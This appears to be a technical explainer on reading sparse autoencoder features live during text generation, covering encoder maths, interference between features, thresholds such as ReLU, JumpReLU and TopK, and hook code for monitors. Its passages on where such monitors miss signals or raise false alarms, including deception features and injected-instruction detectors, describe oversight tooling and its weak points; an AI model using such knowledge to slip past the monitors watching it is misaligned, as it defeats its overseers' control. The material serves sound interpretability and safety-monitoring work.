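# Live Monitoring of Sparse Autoencoder Features During Text Generation

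## Hidden states, sparse autoencoders and labelled features

Live monitoring of sparse autoencoder features means reading a language model's internal state while the model writes, and converting it into a short list of named concepts for each piece of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate neural network that produces the list. Researchers mostly use SAEs to study how models work. Live monitoring is meant to let software check the list and send an alert when, for instance, a feature labelled "deception" becomes active.

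*AXON*, a small open-source program by 09Catho, connects GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to a display in a web browser. A user types a prompt such as "The capital of France is". For each token (a word or part of a word), the program copies the model's internal state at layer 8, passes it through a sparse autoencoder, keeps the 5 to 30 most active features, looks up their labels on a public website and draws them as glowing dots. The documentation shows the message format with the token "Paris" and two features, "European geography" at 14.3 and "Capital cities" at 11.7, but these numbers don't come from a recorded run. The developer reports that a token takes about 35 milliseconds on a laptop graphics card and about 900 on an Intel processor.

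Such a display is easy to overinterpret. In *Watch a Language Model Think*, amaljithkuttamath describes a GPT-2 feature for temperature that correctly became active on "Water boils at a temperature of". The model then gave the answer as 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The feature's activation identified the topic but did not indicate that the answer would be wrong.

### What there is to read

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then the surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the cycle. Goodfire, an American start-up that builds interpretability tools, divides this work into two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, then generates the reply token by token, with each token depending on those before it.

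In each cycle, the text passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 26 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. For every token, the model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 2,304 in the Gemma model, according to *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026). Each layer reads the list and adds its own result to it, so the list is a running sum of everything the earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The monitor reads the hidden state, which is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

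Monitoring uses an autoencoder rather than single neurons, the units inside the layers that each output one number, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this polysemanticity. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so someone watching only neuron 1 couldn't tell "cat" from "chair".

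*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) states two hypotheses that suggest how a program could read concepts from hidden states. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, meaning a particular weighted mixture of all the numbers in a hidden state. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few of them are present at once.

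Researchers now disagree about how muddled neurons are. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay arguing that researchers had misread much of the early evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is roughly 90%, counted slightly differently. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that knowing part of what a neuron does can ever guarantee a complete picture. The dispute matters more to whether anyone needs an autoencoder than to whether a given feature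 reading is accurate.

### What the autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state *x*, spreads it over a much longer list *f* that consists almost entirely of zeros, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\text{encode}}\; f \;\text{(wide, mostly zeros)}\; \xrightarrow{\text{decode}}\; \hat{x} \approx x$$

Each position in the long list is a feature, and the number in that position is the feature's activation. The decoder multiplies each active feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to approximate the hidden state. The part of the hidden state missing from this approximation is the reconstruction error, which no feature captures.

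The training objective penalises both the distance between *x* and its reconstruction and activity in the long list. Shu and colleagues explain that without the second penalty, an autoencoder could simply memorise its input and separate nothing. A heavier penalty on activity leaves fewer features active but usually makes the reconstruction worse, so whoever trains the autoencoder has to balance the two.

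According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), an autoencoder that Goodfire trained on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features. The commonly used autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B have about 16,000 features each. On average, between 59 and 141 of these are active on a token, depending on the layer. That is less than 1%, so a display can show the most active features and still be readable.

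Training does not specify what any of the autoencoder's features should mean. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes an automated way of explaining features, stresses that people have to infer the meaning afterwards. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe the common method, which is to collect texts on which a feature is active and ask an ordinary language model what they have in common. The answer becomes the label, so a label on a live display is a hypothesis, usually a model's, about what a numbered unit means.

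### Probes, steering and two measures of error

The main alternative to reading features is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on hidden states from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies. A crude way to get a probe direction for cats is to average the hidden states over many texts about cats and use that average as the direction. Training a probe starts with a chosen concept and finds a direction for it, whereas training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of directions that are matched to concepts afterwards. Steering means adding a direction to the hidden state, or subtracting it, to see how the output changes.

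A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples it flags at a chosen threshold. This rate matters a great deal in live use, since a rate of 1% over 10,000 harmless replies means 100 false alarms. A detector with a good AUROC can still have an intolerable false-positive rate.

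### How labelled features became public

In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover interpretable features from a small one-layer transformer. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that the method also worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained autoencoders with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the hidden states of its middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning that they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

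One feature in that study was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other landmarks. Others related to deception, power-seeking and security holes in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the mere existence of these features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders could not attach their own monitors. Open models made this possible at scale. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, hundreds of free autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models, and a separate group followed with Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. In September 2024 Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a chat window where users could inspect and change the features of Llama-3-8B. The company later did the same for a 70-billion-parameter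 Llama model, then deprecated its demo interface and API in February 2026.

Goodfire also learned that autoencoders trained on ordinary web text found interesting features but transferred less well to chat. The company guessed that many features that influence a chat model's behaviour occur on the special markers that structure a conversation, which web text doesn't contain. The newest releases differ in how fully they cover chat models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers every size of Gemma 3 and includes tools for the chat versions; *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives the technical details. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, covers seven models but uses the chat-tuned version for only one of them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to fill that gap for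 smaller Qwen3 models, and in June 2026 promised the weights for "the coming months".

| Release | Language models | Layers with residual-stream autoencoders | Features per autoencoder | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | All | 16,000 or 262,000; up to 1 million at four depths | About 10 to 150, depending on version |
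| Qwen-Scope (*Qwen-Scope*) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models; chat version only for Qwen3.5-27B | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He and colleagues) | Chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | All for 1.7B and 4B; layers 0 to 8 for 8B | 16,000 or 65,000 (1.7B) | 80 or 160 (1.7B) |

A downloaded autoencoder has numbered features without names. 09Catho's program gets its labels from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features with their labels and the texts that activate them. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and 4 terabytes of data. Neuronpedia's current list of hosted autoencoders includes ones for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

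Coverage on the site is uneven, however. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses Gemma Scope 2 features to select training data, looked up its four most important features there. Three had no recorded activations to support a label, and one of those also had no label. The fourth had both, but its examples (spaces before numbers, the apostrophe in "Let's") didn't clearly fit the label. Four features are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but anyone building a monitor should check for them.

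Speed has become less of an obstacle. Lin's *Introducing interp-engine* (2026) presents software that reads and alters a model's internal values at 34 standard points while generating text at what he calls near-production speed. But some of the original enthusiasm for SAEs has faded. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in the post announcing Gemma Scope 2 that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. According to Astral Codex Ten's history, attempts to detect lies with SAE features generally failed to beat simpler methods.

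### Reading, scoring and steering

People often cite demonstrations of one use of features as evidence for another. A live reading measures a feature's activation while the model is still writing the reply, early enough for software to stop the reply or call in a person. The same calculation works on a stored transcript. Since a token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, running the same tokens through the same model later should give the same readings, apart from small rounding differences. Scoring afterwards can't prevent anything in that reply, but it is faster, because the model can process the whole text in parallel, and it lets the scorer use later tokens when judging earlier ones.

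The model that processes a stored text may not be the one that wrote it. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a user pastes in a finished text, the software runs a language model over it, and a classifier uses the feature activations to decide whether a human or an AI wrote it. The interface then shades the tokens on which the most influential features are active. These features describe how that language model represents the text, and they can't show what happened inside the person or model that wrote it.

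*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do this kind of research, distinguishes measuring a feature's activation from steering with the feature. The activation measures how strongly a text expresses the feature. Steering changes the model's hidden state by adding the feature's decoder direction, which tests what the feature causes. Qwen-Scope's example combines scoring stored text with steering. A Qwen3 model received an English prompt and mixed Chinese into its answer. The researchers ranked features by their activation on that answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it during generation. The Chinese then disappeared. This is decent evidence that the feature contributed to the fault in that case, but it gives little indication of how often a live alarm on the same feature would be right. Measuring that would require counting activations on many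 ordinary replies.

Steering can also damage the model in ways unrelated to the steered concept. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a test that strengthened a pirate feature and asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and at around 0.5 the style changed completely. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but the language model grading the answers still gave a high score. Goodfire also found that steering worked best with narrower, sparser autoencoders around the middle of the model, and expected classification to benefit from wider ones in early or late layers. An autoencoder that steers well may therefore be a poor choice for monitoring.

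## Computing a feature's activation from a hidden state

People often describe a live monitor as "projecting the hidden state onto a feature direction". This phrase can refer to two different calculations, which can give different answers about whether a feature is present. Anyone reading a monitor's numbers needs to know which calculation produced them.

The simpler one is a dot product. A program multiplies each number in the hidden state *x* by the matching number in the feature's decoder direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

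$$\text{projection}_i = d_i \cdot x$$

If the decoder direction has length 1, its dot product with the hidden state measures how far the hidden state extends along it. The calculation uses no other features and no threshold, so the result is almost never exactly zero.

The other calculation is the one that the autoencoder's encoder performs:

$$f_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i\big)$$

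The vector wᵢ is the encoder direction, which is separate from dᵢ. The vector b_dec is an offset that the decoder adds to every reconstruction, so it represents a hidden state with no active features. The number bᵢ is this feature's bias, and σ is a function that turns most results into zero. The value inside the outer brackets is the feature's score (papers usually call it the pre-activation), and applying σ to it gives the feature activation.

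*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as a pair of directions. The encoder direction controls whether the feature becomes active, and the decoder direction is what the feature contributes when active. According to the paper, earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone. This probably explains why people use the plain projection.

Published formulas differ on the offset. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) gives an encoder that subtracts a bias vector from *x* first. Templeton and colleagues and He and colleagues leave the subtraction out. Mathematically this changes little, because

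$$w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i = w_i \cdot x + (b_i - w_i \cdot b_{\text{dec}})$$

and an encoder without the subtraction can learn a bias that already includes it. In code it matters a lot. Subtracting the offset for an autoencoder that learned without it shifts each feature's score by a constant, and the constant differs between features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar shift that comes from the average hidden state. If the constant part of a score is much larger than the part that varies with the text, the feature is active on everything or on nothing. Templeton and colleagues also rescaled the hidden states before encoding them, so a monitor for their autoencoder would have to apply the same rescaling.

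### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

The rule σ has three common versions. The oldest, ReLU, keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that ReLU's weakness is using a single threshold both to determine whether a feature is active and as the zero point for measuring its strength. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates the result with a feature whose score is low, but sometimes still positive, when the feature is absent. ReLU keeps those positive scores as weak activations. Lowering the bias would remove them, but would also reduce every genuine activation by the same amount.

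JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed for these autoencoders, gives each feature its own learned threshold. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. TopK instead ranks the scores of all features on a token, keeps the *k* highest and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose three features score 0.4, 1.5 and 3, and the first is a false positive. ReLU outputs all three scores unchanged. If every bias is lowered by 1, it outputs 0, 0.5 and 2. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 outputs 0, 1.5 and 3. TopK with *k* = 1 outputs 0, 0 and 3, which removes the second feature even though it was a true positive.

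ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders are all in use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 3 and TopK autoencoders for Qwen and Llama models. The main difference for a monitor is that a program can compute one ReLU or JumpReLU feature without computing the others. If the model has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, watching 20 such features takes about 82,000 multiplications per token. A TopK autoencoder with 65,536 features needs about 268 million, because no feature's activation is known until every feature has a score. That is still only a few percent of the computation an 8-billion-parameter model does per token.

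TopK's dependence on other features is a bigger problem than the extra computation. A feature can drop to zero while its own score stays the same, because unrelated features scored higher on that token. A zero can therefore mean either that the concept is absent or that too many other features scored higher. Some autoencoders avoid this by selecting the highest scores across a batch of tokens during training (BatchTopK) and then using a fixed threshold during inference, so each feature can again be read on its own.

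### Where interference comes from

Suppose that the autoencoder's account of a hidden state is right, apart from some reconstruction error ε:

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j d_j + \varepsilon$$

If all decoder directions have length 1, taking the dot product with dᵢ after removing the offset gives

$$d_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j) + d_i \cdot \varepsilon$$

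The first term is the feature's own activation, which the monitor is meant to measure. The second is interference from every other active feature, each of which adds its activation multiplied by the overlap between its direction and dᵢ. The overlap can be negative, so these contributions may cancel or add up. The third term is the part of the reconstruction error that lies along dᵢ. A projection of the raw hidden state also contains a constant, dᵢ·b_dec.

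Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) derive the version without offset or error in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. They point out that a single active feature is enough to give an absent one a nonzero projection. Some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.

Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have an overlap of about 1/48 (0.02), positive or negative. If 100 features are active at a strength of 10 each, together they shift an absent feature's projection by roughly 2 (the square root of 100, times 10, divided by 48). That would be tolerable if genuine activations are around 10. But learned directions aren't random, and features for related concepts may overlap far more.

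*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) gives a reason to worry about the error term as well. When the activations are the best possible ones for the features in use, the reconstruction error is perpendicular to the decoder direction of every active feature, so the error term is zero for those features. In the paper's trained autoencoders, the error was only approximately perpendicular. Nothing guarantees that the term is zero for inactive features, which are the ones that cause false alarms.

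### An example in two dimensions

Take three features with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), and an offset b = (2, 0). A hidden state contains feature 2 at a strength of 5 and nothing else:

$$x = (2, 0) + 5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)$$

Projecting *x* onto d₁ gives 5, although feature 1 is absent. Subtracting the offset lowers this to 3. The remaining 3 is interference from feature 2, which has a strength of 5 and whose direction d₂ overlaps d₁ by 0.6 (5 × 0.6 = 3). A state that contains only feature 1, at a strength of 3, is (5, 0). Its raw projection onto d₁ is also 5, so the raw projection can't distinguish the two states.

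Now let feature 1 have the encoder direction w₁ = (1, −0.75) and a bias of zero. After we remove the offset, the score is 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.75 = 0 for the first state and 3 for the second. Both scores are correct because w₁ has a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂.

This encoder direction can still give the wrong activation. In two dimensions, those two requirements completely determine w₁, and its dot product with d₃ is −1.2. If features 1 and 3 are both present at a strength of 5, feature 1's score is 5 − 6 = −1, which ReLU sets to 0, so a strong feature appears absent. Real encoders have thousands of dimensions, which makes such requirements easier to satisfy, but they also have many more features and therefore more requirements.

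A monitor could raise its threshold instead of using a better direction. Suppose it reads feature 2 with d₂ itself. The table shows each feature's projection after the offset is removed, whether feature 2 passes a fixed threshold of 3.5, and which feature TopK with *k* = 1 would keep.

| Actually present | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | Feature 2 above 3.5? | Kept by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 at 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.4 | Yes, correct | Feature 2, correct |
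| Feature 1 at 5 | 5 | 3 | −3 | No, correct | Feature 1, correct |
| Feature 3 at 5 | −3 | 1.4 | 5 | No, correct | Feature 3, correct |
| Feature 2 at 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.56 | No, wrong | Feature 2, correct |
| Features 1 and 3 at 5 each | 2 | 4.4 | 2 | Yes, wrong | Feature 2, wrong |

The threshold of 3.5 excludes the false scores of 3 and 1.4, but it also misses a genuine activation of feature 2 at a strength of 2. A threshold low enough to catch that activation would have to be below 2, so it would also admit the false score of 3. A threshold of 4.7 would exclude the false 4.4 in the last row as well, but it would miss every genuine activation weaker than 4.7. TopK handles the weak activation correctly because it compares features with one another, but both TopK and the threshold of 3.5 fail in the last row. There, features 1 and 3 together produce a state that points almost exactly along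 d₂, and no calculation that uses only this state could determine with certainty which combination of features produced it.

### What trained encoders do about overlap

Encoders in early autoencoders could not make such corrections. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used tied weights, so each feature's encoder and decoder directions were the same, and a plain projection differs from the encoder's score only by constants. Anthropic's study of a one-layer transformer, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), reported in a passage quoted by k uhlig that when encoder weights were learned separately, features with similar decoder directions had encoder directions offset in a way that prevents crosstalk. A replication by Neel Nanda also found that encoder and decoder directions were moderately different.

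Costa and Tolooshams measured this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using autoencoders with 16,384 features. Another feature *j* contributes to feature *i*'s encoder score in proportion to wᵢ·dⱼ, and to its plain projection in proportion to dᵢ·dⱼ. With separately learned encoders, pairs of features that were often strongly active together tended to have positively overlapping decoder directions, but their wᵢ·dⱼ stayed close to zero. The encoder therefore removed much of the interference that a decoder projection would have included, and did so for the pairs where it would have distorted the scores most.

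Costa and Tolooshams found large overlaps between features. Interactions between pairs of active features amounted to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length when their absolute values were added, and to 15–25% after positive and negative interactions cancelled. The paper also shows that a bias can correct for interference only on average, because the bias is the same on every token while the interference changes with which other features are active.

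According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an autoencoder may learn a decoder direction that matches a known concept while the paired encoder almost never gives the feature a high enough score for TopK to keep it. A developer who picks features by comparing decoder directions with a concept may therefore monitor one that is almost never active.

The full encoder is still an approximation. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when directions overlap without being parallel, no single dot product followed by a fixed rule can give the exact probability that a feature is present. In their example, either rain or a sprinkler could explain a wet lawn. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and so the sprinkler becomes less likely, even though the lawn is just as wet. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder can't fully make this adjustment because it computes each feature from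 one dot product.

An alternative method revises all activations over several steps, so that features that explain the same evidence suppress one another. On 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, its best single features averaged 78.9% accuracy, against about 77.4% for Gemma Scope autoencoders of the same width. The gain is small, and part of it may come from better decoder directions, since the method learned its own. It is also slower because it repeats its steps on every token. On this evidence, an ordinary encoder seems good enough for most monitors, and it is certainly a better default than a plain projection onto the decoder direction.

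### When a plain projection is good enough

A plain projection is a reasonable choice for a direction built from contrasting examples, such as the average hidden state of texts with some property minus the average of texts without it. Such a direction has no separate encoder direction and no list of competing features. The projection still contains constants and interference, but a cutoff chosen on labelled examples accounts for both, as long as live text resembles those examples.

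Such a direction can also capture something that the autoencoder's features don't. Qian and Scherrer gave Gemma 3 4B translation prompts and took the average difference between hidden states from prompts where it translated well into English and those from prompts where it translated poorly into another language. Adding this difference at the last token of the poorly translated prompts pushed the output towards English. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity to the English reference increased by 6.7 points with the addition at layer 15 and by 29.4 at layer 16. No set of sparse features reproduced the effect. Because the experiment tested steering, it doesn't establish that the projection would make a good detector, but it suggests that a monitor restricted to autoencoder features could miss a signal that the model uses.

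It is also defensible to compare projections by subtracting a baseline state's projection from the current state's, along the same direction and at the same layer. This cancels the offset exactly, along with any interference that both states share. In the two-dimensional example, the offset alone projects to 2 on d₁ and *x* projects to 5, but the difference of 3 still comes entirely from feature 2. A baseline therefore needs to resemble the monitored text in everything except the property of interest, which is hard to arrange for open-ended conversation.

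Outside these cases, a plain projection onto a decoder direction doesn't show whether a feature is active, because it has no threshold. The feature's label also may not apply to the projection, because the label describes texts with high feature activations, and the texts with the highest projections may be different.

Another problem in some models is that a single direction holds most of the variance in the hidden states. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports shares of 70–99.9% in the middle layers of ten language models. This variance comes from a few extremely large values that early layers write. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect is mostly confined to the first token. Leaving that token out reduces the share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%.

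If a feature direction in that Qwen model has a cosine of only 0.1 with the dominant direction, the dominant direction still contributes 0.1² × 99.7%, or about 1%, of the total variance to the feature's projection. All other directions together hold just 0.3%, so most of the variation in this projection would have nothing to do with the feature's concept. Encoders don't entirely avoid this problem. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 features in each autoencoder that together reconstruct the dominant direction, which makes them poor candidates for monitoring. Retraining from a different random start produced a different set of these features.

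### Cosine similarity and raw dot products

Some tools report cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(d_i, x) = \frac{d_i \cdot x}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

The cosine measures only how closely two directions agree, so it discards strength, although its fixed range of −1 to 1 makes values look easier to compare. With the offset removed, a state containing only feature 2 has a cosine of exactly 1 with d₂ whether the feature's strength is 5 or 2. The cosine also doesn't remove interference, and both of these states have a cosine of 0.6 with d₁.

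The cosine also falls when unrelated content enters the hidden state, even if the feature's strength stays the same. If a feature with a strength of 5 is alone, its cosine is 1. If a perpendicular feature with a strength of 10 is added, the cosine drops to 0.45, while the dot product stays at 5. In models with a dominant direction, the very large values along it also increase the length of *x*. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which a few such dimensions dominated cosine similarities between words in context.

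Cosine similarity is useful for geometric questions, such as whether two autoencoders have learned the same direction. It can't replace the encoder's score, because the learned biases and thresholds are on the scale of the raw dot product. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a feature with a JumpReLU threshold of 6 would never activate.

### Why 8 on one feature isn't 8 on another

Even correctly computed activations don't share a natural scale. Doubling a ReLU feature's encoder direction and bias while halving its decoder direction turns an activation of 8 into 16 but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this makes the size of activations partly arbitrary. The usual remedies are to force every decoder direction to have length 1 during training or, as Templeton and colleagues did, to multiply the encoder's output by the length of the decoder direction and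 call the product the feature activation. Two monitors can therefore print different numbers for the same feature and hidden state if only one applies this multiplication.

After either correction, two features with an activation of 8 contribute vectors of the same length to the reconstruction. The two concepts may still differ in how certain they are, how prominent they are in the text and how much they matter to the next word. One feature may have a JumpReLU threshold of 7.5, so 8 is the weakest activation it can show, while another with a threshold of 1 rarely exceeds 5. Features also differ in how often they are active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a few were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret, but these were less than 0.06% of the features in an autoencoder with about 131,000.

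The relation between activation strength and meaning also varies within a single feature. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts for each of four features fitted the feature's proposed meaning. Texts with strong activations consistently fitted it, while those with weaker activations fitted less well. The possible causes they listed included interference and weak activations representing related ideas or lower confidence. They chose these four features for their straightforward meanings, so the activation level at which a typical feature becomes a reliable sign of its meaning could be quite different.

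Ranking features by activation, as 09Catho's program does, favours features that usually have high activations and can keep a display from showing one that is unusually strong for that feature. In the program's sample message, "European geography" (14.3) ranks above "Capital cities" (11.7). If the first feature often reaches 40 and the second rarely passes 10, the second activation is more unusual. A fairer ranking would compare each activation with that feature's own range on ordinary text.

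## Reading features inside the generation loop

Comparing a feature's activation with its usual range only helps if the readings are correct, and most mistakes in taking them don't cause an error message. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so an autoencoder accepts a state from the wrong layer and returns a normal-looking list of features. The code for taking readings is short. A program attaches a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer produces its output, and removes it when the reply ends.

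### One generation, step by step

SAELens is a free Python library for loading and running sparse autoencoders. Its *Usage Guide* shows the hook procedure for a single pass through a model, and the pseudocode below extends it to a whole reply.

```
start = 0                              # position of the first new token

def read(layer, inputs, output):
    x = output[0] if output is a tuple else output
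    # x has the shape [sequences, new positions, dimensions]
    f = encode(x, chosen_features)
    send(f, start)
    # no return value, so the model continues with x unchanged

hook = model.layers[L].register_forward_hook(read)
try:
    new, cache = prompt_tokens, empty  # prefill: all prompt positions
    repeat:
        scores, cache = model(new, cache)      # read() runs during this call
        start = start + length(new)
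        token = choose(scores at the last position)
        show(token)
        new = [token]                  # decode: one position
    until token is the end marker
finally:
    hook.remove()
```

L is the layer whose hidden states the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct. During prefill, the hook receives every prompt position at once. For a 200-token prompt and a model with 4,096 dimensions, *x* has shape 1 × 200 × 4,096. At each decode step, the shape is 1 × 1 × 4,096, or 8 × 1 × 4,096 if the program generates eight replies in parallel.

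The decode steps are this small because the cache keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model processes only the newest one. With the cache off, every pass covers the whole text again. The hook also receives all the old positions, and the program has to discard them to avoid counting them repeatedly.

The hook must not return anything, because PyTorch, which most of these tools are built on, replaces the layer's output with whatever the hook returns. SAELens can also insert an autoencoder directly into the model, in which case the later layers receive the reconstruction and monitoring changes the generated text. Its `use_error_term` setting adds the reconstruction error back, so the model continues with its original hidden state.

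A program that adds a hook for each request needs to remove it when the request ends. Otherwise the hooks accumulate, and the tenth request produces every reading ten times.

### When a reading arrives

A token has a hidden state only after the model has processed it as input. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reply is "Paris" followed by a full stop:

| Pass | Tokens the model processes | New readings | Token it then chooses |
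|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prefill) | The, capital, of, France, is | All five prompt tokens | Paris |
| 2 (decode) | Paris | Paris | Full stop |
| 3 (decode) | Full stop | Full stop | End marker |

The reading for "is" comes from the same pass that selects "Paris", so a program can check that reading before showing "Paris". "Paris" has no reading until pass 2. The end marker never gets one, because the model never processes it. If a reply stops at a length limit, its last word also gets no reading unless the program runs one extra pass.

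A monitor that must check every token's own reading before anyone sees the token therefore has to delay the output by one pass. 09Catho reports 35 milliseconds per token on a laptop graphics card, a delay that a human reader wouldn't notice. Waiting is more important when other software will run the reply as a command, since the command's last token could otherwise go unchecked.

Monitoring can also begin before the model generates any output. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that estimates the probability of a hallucination from the hidden state of the last prompt token. A second classifier estimates whether an AI agent's next action will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's result. Both are trained probes, but an autoencoder feature would be available at the same point.

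A display can easily attach readings to the wrong token. If the code pairs each newly chosen token with the latest reading, it shows the features of "is" next to "Paris". The mismatch may look convincing, because the hidden state at "is" is used to predict "Paris" and could well contain features for France and capital cities.

Reading features at every token is worthwhile because some are active only briefly. When amaljithkuttamath prompted GPT-2 with "Do re mi fa sol la", the model began repeating "vida de la". Four features became active in turn, each on one token of the repeating pattern. One reached activations of 35.8, 46.6 and 43.3 in three successive cycles and was inactive in between. A monitor that read only every few tokens could have missed it completely.

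### Mistakes that produce plausible numbers

Autoencoders usually come with a record of the model and the hook point (the exact place in the model) that their training data came from. SAELens provides this record as metadata, but libraries name the same hook point differently. The output of layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B is `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` in TransformerLens, which gives a model's internal values standard names. In Hugging Face Transformers, the usual library for running open models, it is the output of `model.layers[12]`.

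The GPT-2 autoencoder that amaljithkuttamath used is meant for activations at `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, the input to layer 8, which is also the output of layer 7. A developer who sees only the 8 and hooks the output of layer 8 reads the state one layer too late.

It is easy to make a similar mistake with stored hidden states. Transformers can return the states from every layer after a pass, but entry 0 is the state before the first layer. The output of layer *L* is therefore entry *L* + 1, as dams2005 points out in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*. Publishers also make this mistake. For example, the file history of EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* (2024) includes a change titled "Fix off by one error in naming".

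For many models, the last entry that Transformers returns has already been through the model's final normalisation step. The last-layer states from vLLM, a widely used open-source server, have not, according to its *Hidden State Extraction* documentation. The *L* + 1 rule therefore needs checking before it is used with a last-layer autoencoder, such as the one in dams2005's release.

The pseudocode's `output[0]` is correct for versions of Transformers that return a layer's output as a tuple with the hidden states first. Other versions return the hidden states directly, and there `output[0]` selects only the first reply in the batch, without raising an error. SAELens' example therefore checks which form it has received.

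A missing normalisation step is harder to notice. dams2005 offers two autoencoders for layer 7 of the same model, one for raw hidden states and one that normalises each state first. SAELens applies the normalisation automatically, but a developer who copies out a few encoder directions to save computation has to add it by hand.

TransformerLens's default loading function changes the model's weights, which preserves its predictions but alters its hidden states. Most autoencoders were trained on unmodified hidden states, so this can make the feature readings wrong. SAELens therefore recommends loading models with `from_pretrained_no_processing`.

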